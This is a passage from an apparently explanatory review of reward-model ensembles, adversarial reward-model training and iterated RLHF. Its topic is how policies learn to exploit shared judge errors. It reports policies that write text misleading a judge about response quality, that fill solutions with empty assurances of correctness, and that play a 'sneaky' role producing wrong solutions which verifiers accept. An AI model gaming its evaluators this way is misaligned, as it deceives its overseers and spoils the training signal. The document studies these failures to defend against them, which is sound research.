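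Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the members' scores alone can identify the shared error. Their proof uses any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. If the true quality were q + h instead of q, and each member's error were e_j − h instead of e_j, every score would stay the same, because each score is the sum of quality and error and h cancels. The same scores are therefore consistent with different true qualities and different shared errors.

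The ensemble members gave response C from the earlier example scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. C may be a good response worth about 2, or it may be worth −1, with each member overrating it by about three points. Adding a hundred more members with scores near 2 would not help distinguish between these cases.

To tell these cases apart, a developer needs either information from outside the ensemble, such as a human label or an exact check of the answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise. CARE, a method for combining judges, assumes that a few hidden factors affect all the judges' scores and is designed to separate those factors from quality. In Afrin and Shihab's test with five reward models, CARE chose correct answers no more often than the plain mean did. But the policy solved only about 3% of the problems, so the test could hardly have detected a modest improvement.

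### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement could still be a useful warning in practice if exploits usually cause at least some error that differs between ensemble members. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested an early version of this idea. They fine-tuned many reward models from a single pretrained model on human comparisons of summaries, giving each a new final layer and a different random half of the data. They then used disagreement among the models to select 4,096 training comparisons from a large pool. If disagreement shows where the models need more data, training on the comparisons with the most disagreement should improve them most, but this worked no better than choosing comparisons at random.

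A second experiment measured the link between disagreement and error directly. The researchers trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and checked whether the ensembles disagreed most where they were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. The researchers calculated that the higher correlation explains about 13% of the variation in error.

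Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models in their ensemble were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later compared pretrain and finetune ensembles, and their results support that suspicion. But Gleave and Irving tested their ensemble on ordinary summaries, and disagreement between the reward models might be more informative for the unusual responses that optimisation produces.

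Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a gold reward model, then measured how the models' disagreement correlated with the gold score. On ordinary responses from the policy, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On responses from an adversary, it was −0.70, so responses with more disagreement tended to score lower.

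The second figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the researchers had trained the adversary to write responses that the first reward model scored high and the second scored low. The first model's scores were similar in both sets of responses, so high disagreement in the adversary's set mostly meant a low score from the second model, which was usually right. The experiment shows that disagreement is a good warning of exploits that work on only some members of an ensemble. But the test set could contain few exploits that worked on both models, because those would have earned the adversary little reward. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that all the reward models wrongly rate as good.

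Early in training, a policy writes ordinary responses, and penalising disagreement on these mostly adds noise to the reward. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that large disagreement is useful for finding exploits, but that penalising all disagreement during training is less than ideal.

### How often different models make the same mistake

If members trained from the same model share too many errors, an obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers. Several studies have measured how independent such models are, mostly using questions with known answers.

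*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM benchmark and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

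Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models' errors should coincide more often than if they chose at random. For an ensemble, a tempting wrong answer is still a shared error, whatever makes it tempting. On HELM, the errors of two models from the same company coincided about 2 percentage points more often than those of other pairs. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their errors coincided about 13 points more often than those of an average pair. As models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike.

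*Great Models Think Alike* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore measured how much more often two models give the same answer than independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions made the models only slightly more similar, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

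Goel and colleagues also found that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. Their marks correlated with the similarity of mistakes even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

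The effective number of members is the number of independent judges to which a panel with correlated errors is equivalent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated it for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

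The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items. If the errors had been independent, a majority of nine such judges would have been right on about 94%. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. A penalty for disagreement would not have lowered the scores of those wrong answers.

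Using judges from different developers helped little. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent judges. Seven judges with the original average correlation would have been worth 2.09, so the best judges' errors were more correlated than that average. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more similar and lowered the full panel's worth to 1.94 independent judges.

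Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagree about some of the sentences in the items. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67. Simulated panels of ten human annotators were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8. The result also held on RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models, which is closer to the task of an ensemble. The nine judges were worth 1.99 on that set.

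Newer models also seem to share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a benchmark, reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting gives no way to identify which one.

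Kohli likewise found that the best judge did about as well as the panel or better. This is consistent with the gains from ensembles in the previous section, because those experiments compared ensembles with the average single reward model, not the best one. Finding the best one requires an answer key, which a developer who needs a reward model usually doesn't have, and accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show which model is best. An ensemble can therefore be a sensible choice even when it is worth only two independent members.

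### Exploits that carry over to other judges

All these measurements come from fixed sets of questions. Training a policy against one evaluator pushes it toward responses that the evaluator overrates, and other evaluators may share those errors more or less often than they share errors on ordinary questions.

Some exploits do not transfer between reward models. Bukharin and colleagues tried exploits found against one large reward model on others and saw weak transfer at best, with none between NVIDIA's two Nemotron reward models. This was partly by design, since the adversary that attacked the larger Nemotron model earned reward for low scores from the smaller one, and its training therefore selected against exploits that would work on both.

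In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a test without such a filter. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller judges and tracked the gold judge's score.

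Policies trained against non-reasoning judges soon earned almost full marks from them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. The exploits the policies learned worked on the small judge but not on the gold judge, so an ensemble containing both could have rejected them.

With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's score rose along with the training judge's. But in the case the researchers examined most closely, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had learned to write text that misled the judge about the response's quality instead of doing what the user had asked. It did this consistently in the 100 or so examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against the exploit, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

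The same policy also misled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, where the judge compares two responses instead of scoring one. On creative writing, the policy beat the benchmark's reference model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and policies that started from two other models did worse on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so the result is weak evidence about judges from other developers.

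The exploits seem to have carried over to the gold judge because the small judge had learned to reason like it. When the researchers trained reasoning judges on only the gold judge's scores, without its reasoning, policies again found exploits that worked only on the training judge. Agreement scores could not have predicted this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 4-billion-parameter judge trained on its reasoning scored 85.9, and the one trained without it scored 85.1. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained without the reasoning scored higher, at 87.8, yet exploits of that judge did not mislead the gold judge. To find out whether two evaluators share exploits, developers therefore have to train a policy against one and check its responses with the other. Someone still has to read those responses in case both evaluators are wrong.

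## Whether an ensemble removes exploits or delays them

Fewer responses can exploit every member of an ensemble than can exploit a single reward model, so a policy usually needs more search to find one that does. *Search* means trying responses and favouring those that score well, whether through best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. A defence *delays* an exploit if more search still finds it, and *removes* it if some honest response always scores at least as high, however much the policy searches. Experiments only test a limited amount of search, so an exploit delayed past that limit looks the same as one that was removed.

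### How fast the error grows

Afrin and Shihab consider a policy that writes K responses to one prompt, from which the system keeps the one with the highest mean score. The *overstatement* is the amount by which that response's score exceeds its true quality. If the error in the mean score has variance v, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v log K),

leaving out any constant that the ensemble adds to all the scores for the prompt. The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v.

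To prove the bound, let z_k be the error on response k. For any positive t, the largest of the K values e^(t·z_k) can't exceed their sum, and under the assumption each value averages at most e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v). This gives the bound, because the selected response's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors.

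With v = 1, the bound is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. It grows slowly but without limit, since squaring the number of candidates always multiplies it by √2.

An ensemble lowers v to σ²/J_eff, where σ² is the variance of one member's error and J_eff is the effective number of members, so the bound becomes σ√(2 log K / J_eff). The bound stays the same if log K grows in proportion to J_eff, so if one reward model reaches a certain error with K candidates, the ensemble reaches it with K^(J_eff). The table gives the number of candidates at which the largest error in an ensemble's mean score equals the largest error one reward model makes among 100 candidates. These numbers hold if errors are normally distributed and independent across candidates.

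| Ensemble | Effective members | Candidates by the formula | Candidates by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 2,150 | about 1,000 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| Five independent members | 5 | 10 billion | about 50 million |

The last two columns differ because the formula is accurate only for very large K. For the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution, it gives 3.0 standard deviations, but the true average is 2.5. On either calculation, an ensemble with correlated members delays exploits so little that a developer could reach them without intending to, since Coste and colleagues sampled 12,500 responses per prompt. If the ensemble had five independent members, best-of-n sampling could hardly reach them.

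The bound is tight only for the largest error, whose expected value approaches √(2v log K) as K grows if the errors are independent and normal. The overstatement stays lower because the highest-scoring response often doesn't have the largest error. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, with up to 32 candidates, the largest error was at most 79% of the bound and the overstatement at most 56%. The bound on *regret*, the quality lost by not picking the best candidate, is twice as large, and regret was at most 12% of it.

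Real reward models show a similar gap between overstatement and regret. With 32 candidates, going from one reward model to four cut overstatement by 33% for one small policy and 46% for another, but cut regret by only 10% and 16%. These figures are approximate because another reward model served as the standard of quality.

Assuming normally distributed errors also makes search look safer than it is, because such errors slow the rise in true quality but never reverse it. If true quality is normally distributed with the same variance as one member's error, selecting with a single reward model achieves 71% of the improvement of a perfect evaluator, however many candidates there are. Five members at ρ = 0.5 achieve 79%, and an unlimited number achieves 82%. True quality can fall only if the evaluator overrates some bad responses by far more than a normal distribution would allow.

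The bound also covers search in which each new response depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given what the search has already found. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that all the members overrate. It is also hard to measure how much search is safe. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit on the error, which a developer can compute from labelled examples without assuming normally distributed errors, and tested it on school mathematics problems. With 80 pairs of responses, this limit was never lower than the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

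One recent theorem describes conditions under which adding reward models removes exploits rather than delaying them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a fixed KL penalty, a policy optimised for the mean of J reward models approaches the true quality of a policy optimised for a perfect reward model, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. The proof assumes that the reward models' errors on each response average to zero across training runs, which rules out shared errors. The paper leaves systematic errors to future work. If every training run produces a reward model that overrates long answers, adding members brings the policy closer to one that is optimal for quality plus a length bonus.

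### A rare exploit that works on every member

An exploit often either works or fails, so a threshold models it better than a normal distribution does. Suppose an ensemble uses its members' minimum score, so an exploit succeeds only if it works on every member. For each member, 1 response in 100 hits a flaw specific to that member, independently of the other members' flaws. Another 1 in 1,000 hits a flaw that all the members share.

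With a single reward model, about 1.1% of responses are successful exploits, so a policy that samples at random needs about 91 tries on average to find one. A second member raises the average to about 909 tries, and five members raise it to about 1,000. A hundred members would leave it at 1,000, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the shared flaw. Without that flaw, five members would raise it to 10 billion. For practical purposes, the ensemble removes the exploits that are specific to one member, but the shared flaw still lets the policy find an exploit in only about 11 times as many tries as with a single model.

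In reinforcement learning, a policy has to find an exploit many times before the exploit dominates its responses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how many. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to occasionally produce 14 kinds of worthless answer that language model judges sometimes accept as correct, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They then trained the policy against one judge at a time. They calculated each kind's *exposure* by multiplying the number of responses per training step by the share that are of that kind and by the share of those that the judge accepts.

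Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of answer to take off was the one with the highest exposure, but it was the kind the judge accepted most readily in only six. The step at which it took off was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, and by then the policy had been rewarded for it between 234 and 804 times. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of answer by rule. The policy exploited another kind each time, and exposure had correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs.

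These experiments did not include ensembles, but they suggest how long the delay in the threshold example would last. With 256 responses per step, as in this study, the policy would at first collect 2.8 rewards per step for exploits with one reward model and 0.26 with five. If an exploit takes off after 500 rewards, it does so around step 180 with one reward model and around step 1,950 with five. Both would happen somewhat sooner in practice, because the policy produces an exploit more often as training reinforces it. The study's runs lasted 300 steps. In an experiment of that length, the exploit would take off with the single reward model but not with the ensemble, and researchers might well conclude that the ensemble had removed it.

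An exploit can also fail to take off because honest answers are rewarded just as well. On problems that the policy usually solved, no exploit took off within 300 steps, even with an exposure of 9.4 rewards per step, while 1.9 was enough on hard problems. The training method compares each response with others to the same prompt. If the judge accepts most of the honest answers, an accepted exploit gains little, and a kind of answer that the judge accepts less often than the group average tends to die out. More search wouldn't remove this protection, but the protection depends on how well the policy can do the task, not on the number of evaluators.

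### Why two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards, or penalizing their variance, practically eliminates overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Based on a long reinforcement learning run, they add that performance would seem to stay close to its best "no matter how far the model is optimized". Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and they describe their results on real data as more negative than those of the earlier study. The two studies used different labels, amounts of search and evaluators, and each difference helps explain the disagreement.

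In the first study, a gold reward model supplied the preference labels and also defined true quality, so the results can't reveal any flaw that the gold model shared with the ensemble. The label noise was also random, so unlike the slight human preference for length and copying in the second study, it didn't teach the reward models to favour any particular kind of bad response. The errors in the synthetic experiment were probably mostly the kind that an ensemble can correct.

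Each study searched further than the other in some respect. In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues reached 8.4 nats of KL divergence, against about 3.2 nats for best-of-64 in the other study. They stopped there because generating and scoring the responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and each further nat would have multiplied that time by 2.7. Even at 8.4 nats, they found overoptimization hard to observe when the labels were clean, so its absence with an ensemble is weak evidence that the ensemble prevented it. The cautious rules' success with noisy labels is better evidence, because single reward models did overoptimize there.

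The studies conflict over reinforcement learning, which moves a policy much further than best-of-n does. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during training runs of 3,000 steps and extended one run to 10,000. The cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization, and the long run included one, so we can't tell from it what the ensemble would have done alone. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, at each of several KL penalties and compared the final policies. They argue that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses at its distance from the starting point. A curve traced during one run can therefore understate how much exploitation is possible at each distance.

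Their results for a helpful assistant clearly show a delay. The table gives the average score from the larger T5 evaluator after training against reward models with 220 million parameters. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores. A lower KL coefficient lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
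|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the three score almost the same. As it weakens, the single reward model peaks at a penalty of 0.1 and then declines steeply. The pretrain ensemble improves until 0.05 and reaches a higher peak, but loses about 30% of its score by 0.025. Subtracting the members' standard deviation doesn't help, as the pretrain ensemble then scores only 0.64 at the weakest penalty.

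The choice of evaluator matters most when the ensemble's members are large. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 as an evaluator because, unlike their T5 evaluator, it was not trained on the ensemble's preference data. Its evaluations showed more reward hacking in policies trained against the 3-billion-parameter reward models. The T5 results alone would have suggested that large, separately pretrained ensembles eliminate overoptimization, because the T5 score for pretrain ensembles with 770-million- or 3-billion-parameter members never fell as the penalty weakened.

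The later study doesn't entirely discredit the earlier one. Eisenstein and colleagues report reinforcement learning results for the mean, the median and the standard-deviation penalty, but not for the minimum, which was one of the two rules that worked best for Coste and colleagues. Both of their evaluators are also models, and they did not ask people to rate the final responses. Coste and colleagues' phrase "practically eliminates" fairly describes the synthetic best-of-n results. The claim that performance would hold however far optimisation went has much less support, and the experiments with human preferences count against it.

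A later experiment uses problems with known answers instead of a gold model or learned evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of its probability of answering "Yes". With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

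The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. This result is stronger than it would be with an ordinary mean, because averaging logarithms comes close to giving each evaluator a veto. If three evaluators answer "Yes" with 99% probability and the fourth with 0.1%, the reward is −1.73, the same as if all four had given 18%. The policy still found text that worked on most of the evaluators, as this reward required.

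Giving the evaluator outside information worked better. In runs where the policy was again its own evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer into some of the evaluation prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of prompts included the answer and declined only slightly when 1% did. The 1% result is surprising because an exploit would still work on the other 99% of prompts. The logarithm in the reward may explain this. A wrong answer that gets a "Yes" probability of 0.1% when the evaluator can see the truth loses 6.9 points, which averages to 0.07 per prompt if 1% of prompts include the truth. An exploit that raises the probability from 95% to 99% on the other prompts gains only 0.04.

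### Comparing the rules directly

If every rule only delays shared exploits, the choice of rule depends on which gives the best responses for a given amount of search. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on the same candidates: the mean, the minimum, a penalty for disagreement, the best single reward model, CARE, and a weighted mean that gives less weight to members with large or correlated errors. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. A perfect evaluator would have scored 44, the number of problems with at least one correct answer.

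The mean picked a correct answer on 12 problems. The minimum, the penalty and the weighted mean each did so on 13, CARE on 11 and the best single model on 9. None of these differences from the mean is statistically reliable. For the three rules that did slightly better, the confidence interval runs from about 2 percentage points worse than the mean to 4 points better. The mean also overrated the selected answers less than the minimum and the penalty did, and only the weighted mean matched it. Using five reward models did better than using one by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over the five single models, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

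The mean did well here partly because the researchers had first put all the scores on a common scale. *EvoLM* (2026), which trains language models to write their own scoring criteria, also compares ways of combining five small judges. Averaging reached 37.9% on a benchmark for reward models, while the best other rule reached 46.2%. *EvoLM* attributes averaging's lower score to differences in how the judges used the scale, which scrambled the ranking when their scores were averaged. Adding judges did not improve the training signal under any rule.

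Both comparisons are small, and the first used a 360-million-parameter policy that rarely solved a problem. Sampling 32 answers is also very little search, about 2.5 nats. A rule that makes no difference at 32 candidates could still delay an exploit that appears only with thousands, as the cautious rules may have done in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

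## Training reward models against an adversary

A developer can also look for exploits before the policy finds them and train the reward model to give them low scores. This requires an adversary to find candidate responses and a *verdict*, a way to decide whether a candidate really is bad. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested making the reward function an agent that searches for situations the learning system rates highly and a person rates low. They did not build it, and paying people to label every candidate would be expensive. In 2025 Bukharin and colleagues built a version for language models, Adv-RM, in which a second reward model gives the verdict.

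### How Adv-RM works

The method starts with two reward models, the target R₁ and a second one, R₂, and rescales their scores so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary begins as a copy of the ordinary policy. Reinforcement learning then trains it to write responses that R₁ scores high and R₂ scores low. Its reward for response y to prompt x is

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x).

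The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the ordinary policy's responses to the same prompt. A response below the threshold gets a reward of R₁(x, y) minus a constant large enough that any response that clears the threshold gets a higher reward.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because two reward models can give a response different scores that are both high. Adv-RM therefore gives R₂ the larger weight, with λ between 8 and 12. At λ = 10, a one-point drop in R₂ raises the adversary's reward as much as a ten-point rise in R₁. The adversary's reward is highest for a response that R₁ scores just above average and R₂ scores very low. By the strict test of success described earlier, the full method succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter target on 93% of training prompts. The figure fell to 16% with equal weights. It fell to zero without the threshold, presumably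 because the adversary then wrote text that both reward models scored low.

Bukharin and colleagues collect the responses that the adversary writes throughout its training. They keep those that clear the threshold and have a value of R₁ − λR₂ more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each one becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response is an ordinary response to the same prompt, chosen from those that R₁ scores above average. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model the same way, add the new pairs and train again. They stop after two rounds because the attack no longer works.

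Nobody checks the pairs, so if R₂ underrates a good response, the adversary can find that response too, and the new reward model will learn R₂'s mistake. The method therefore depends on most of the responses the adversary finds actually being bad.

### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues tested this on three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. Four annotators, blind to which method produced each response, compared about 50 pairs per method. An attack succeeded if the annotators ranked the pair in the opposite order from the target reward model. Two language models also judged the pairs. The last column gives the human judgments of a simpler attack, which trains a policy on a reward model's score for three times as many steps as is best.

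| Target | Adv-RM, human verdict | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Overoptimized policy, human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Ordinary overoptimization was a poor way to collect exploits. In a separate test with a gold reward model, the overoptimized policy's responses were often good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting.

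Human and model verdicts differ most in the second row, where Llama 405B missed most of the attacks that people recognised. The target in that row is also built on a Llama model, so the two may share some blind spots. The exploits differed between targets. The Skywork model, for example, gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Since exploits hardly transferred between targets, each reward model seems to need its own adversary.

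### Effects on policy training

According to the judges, policies trained against Adv-RM's reward models with human preference data kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the ordinary way. In the test with a gold reward model, the best gold score reached during training rose only a little. The main benefit was that the policy lost little of that score when training continued. A developer who already knew when to stop would therefore gain little, but developers seldom have a gold score to use in deciding when to stop.

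Adv-RM trained more stably than ensembles that used the mean reward, with or without a standard-deviation penalty. The penalty also lowers the reward for ordinary responses, where disagreement is mostly noise, whereas Adv-RM uses only extreme disagreement.

The method takes 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary training. Ordinary training takes 224, with 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each of the method's two rounds adds 192 hours for the adversary and 32 for a new reward model. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversary's responses are too alike and that the reward model overfits to them.

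*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives some support to the general approach. It reports that policies trained against adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and that a language model judge preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training did not produce significantly better preference scores than a medium amount did.

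RRM, the strongest rival to Bukharin and colleagues' method, uses no adversary. Liu, Xiong and colleagues introduced it in *RRM* (2024) to remove the influence of features, such as length, that make a response more likely to be preferred whatever the prompt. Both responses in an ordinary preference pair address the prompt, so if the preferred one is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by comparing lengths. RRM adds pairs that include responses written for other prompts. A response written for the prompt is labelled as preferred to one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts are labelled as a tie. Long, neatly formatted responses now lose some comparisons, so length and format become less useful for predicting which response is preferred. These labels need no new annotation, because the data already record which prompt each response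 was written for.

RRM raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning items fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a policy's responses with GPT-4's, the win rate corrected for length rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The uncorrected rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. The policy had mostly learned to win about as often with responses 29% shorter.

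Borrowed responses are poor attacks, and none succeeded when Bukharin and colleagues tried them on their target reward model. Training on them still produced a strong reward model, though policy training was less stable than with Adv-RM. RRM can't train a reward model to reject an exploit that depends on the prompt, such as a confident wrong answer to the user's question. An adversary could in principle find such an exploit, so the two methods can complement each other.

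### Exploits that the adversary avoids

The limit that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, that Adv-RM may miss exploits shared by both reward models, follows from the earlier split of a score into true quality q, shared error c and member-specific error u. With R₁ = q + c + u₁ and R₂ = q + c + u₂, the adversary's reward above the threshold is

R₁ − λR₂ = −(λ − 1)(q + c) + u₁ − λu₂.

Quality and shared error enter the adversary's objective only as a sum, so the adversary gains nothing from a bad response that both reward models overrate by the same amount. At λ = 10, each point of shared overrating lowers the objective by nine points. At λ = 1, the sum cancels and only u₁ − u₂ remains. The objective then doesn't favor bad responses over good ones, which is consistent with the low success rate with equal weights.

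The three responses from the earlier example show how strong this effect is. Suppose their first two scores come from R₁ and R₂, and all three responses clear the threshold. Response B, which exploits only the first member, earns 3.2 − 10 × 0.2, or 1.2. The good response A earns −10, and response C, which exploits both members, earns −19. Training therefore steers the adversary away from C even more strongly than from A.

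When the attack stops working after two rounds, this adversary can find no more exploits with this second reward model and this amount of training. That is little evidence about exploits that fool both reward models, because the search avoided those from the start. Having people check the candidates afterwards would remove wrongly labelled pairs, but it would not recover exploits that the adversary had learned not to write. Finding those requires making an outside judgment part of the adversary's reward.

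### Verdicts from people and from known answers

One way to bring in human labels is to treat the policy as the adversary. In *iterated RLHF*, people label fresh responses from the latest policy, a new reward model is trained on those labels, and the policy is trained again. A bad response that every reward model scores highly still gets a low label if people can see that it is bad.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four iterations of RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labelers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and each iteration added labels for responses to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization decreased from one iteration to the next, and it decreased most when each new reward model was trained on the labels from all iterations so far. For most variants, the gains diminished after the third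 iteration. All variants still showed some overoptimization after the fourth, even though the gold labels were correct by definition.

Results also depended on where each new policy started. Restarting from the original policy each time was reliable, but policies that continued from an earlier one often failed to recover from exploits they had already learned, even with a better reward model.

When questions have known answers, a program can check every response, so the adversary can be trained directly on the results. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A small reward model, the "verifier", learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A larger policy, the "prover", played two roles under different prompts. It was rewarded for solutions that the verifier scored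 highly, provided they were correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.

In the main version of the game, a solution that scores above its batch average receives the difference as a reward if its correctness fits the role, and as a penalty if it doesn't. Every other solution receives −1. Each round trains a new reward model on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original policy and the policies of earlier rounds, then trains a new policy against it. The sneaky role is rewarded for any wrong solution that the reward model accepts, whether or not another reward model would accept it too, so it can find the shared exploits that Adv-RM avoids.

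To measure progress, the researchers trained separate adversaries that either played only the sneaky role or just maximised the reward model's score. These adversaries generally needed more steps to find an exploit in each successive round. After the initial round, none could exploit a reward model with a hundredth of the policy's pretraining compute within 8,000 steps. A reward model with a thousandth of the compute remained exploitable until the fourth round. One as large as the policy did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky policy could more easily predict the mistakes of such a similar model. The researchers describe their set of attacks as far from complete, and training may only have delayed some exploits past 8,000 steps.

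The exploits that still worked became harder to see. When GPT-4 rated short passages of the sneaky solutions, the worst passage in each solution stayed poor over the rounds but the average passage improved, so the errors had become more localised. People given 45 seconds per solution also recognised the sneaky ones less often in later rounds, though the study reports design flaws in this pilot. The solutions the policy wrote in its helpful role, by contrast, became easier for people to judge.

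In a simpler variant, closer to ordinary practice, the policy has no roles and trains only on the reward model's score until the policy's accuracy falls below 20%. The next reward model then trains on the policy's solutions, labelled by the answer check. The policy generally took longer to overoptimize with each round, and some reward models withstood 8,000 steps. But the reward models became more robust against the sneaky adversaries only in some cases. Training a reward model on exploits found by one kind of search may therefore leave it vulnerable to exploits found by another.

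The method requires known answers and checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less relevant where any ground truth is too hard or expensive to collect.

### Updating the reward model while the policy trains

The methods above keep the reward model fixed during each policy run, so the policy has the whole run to find errors that the last update missed. Since mid-2025, several projects have instead updated the reward during the run.

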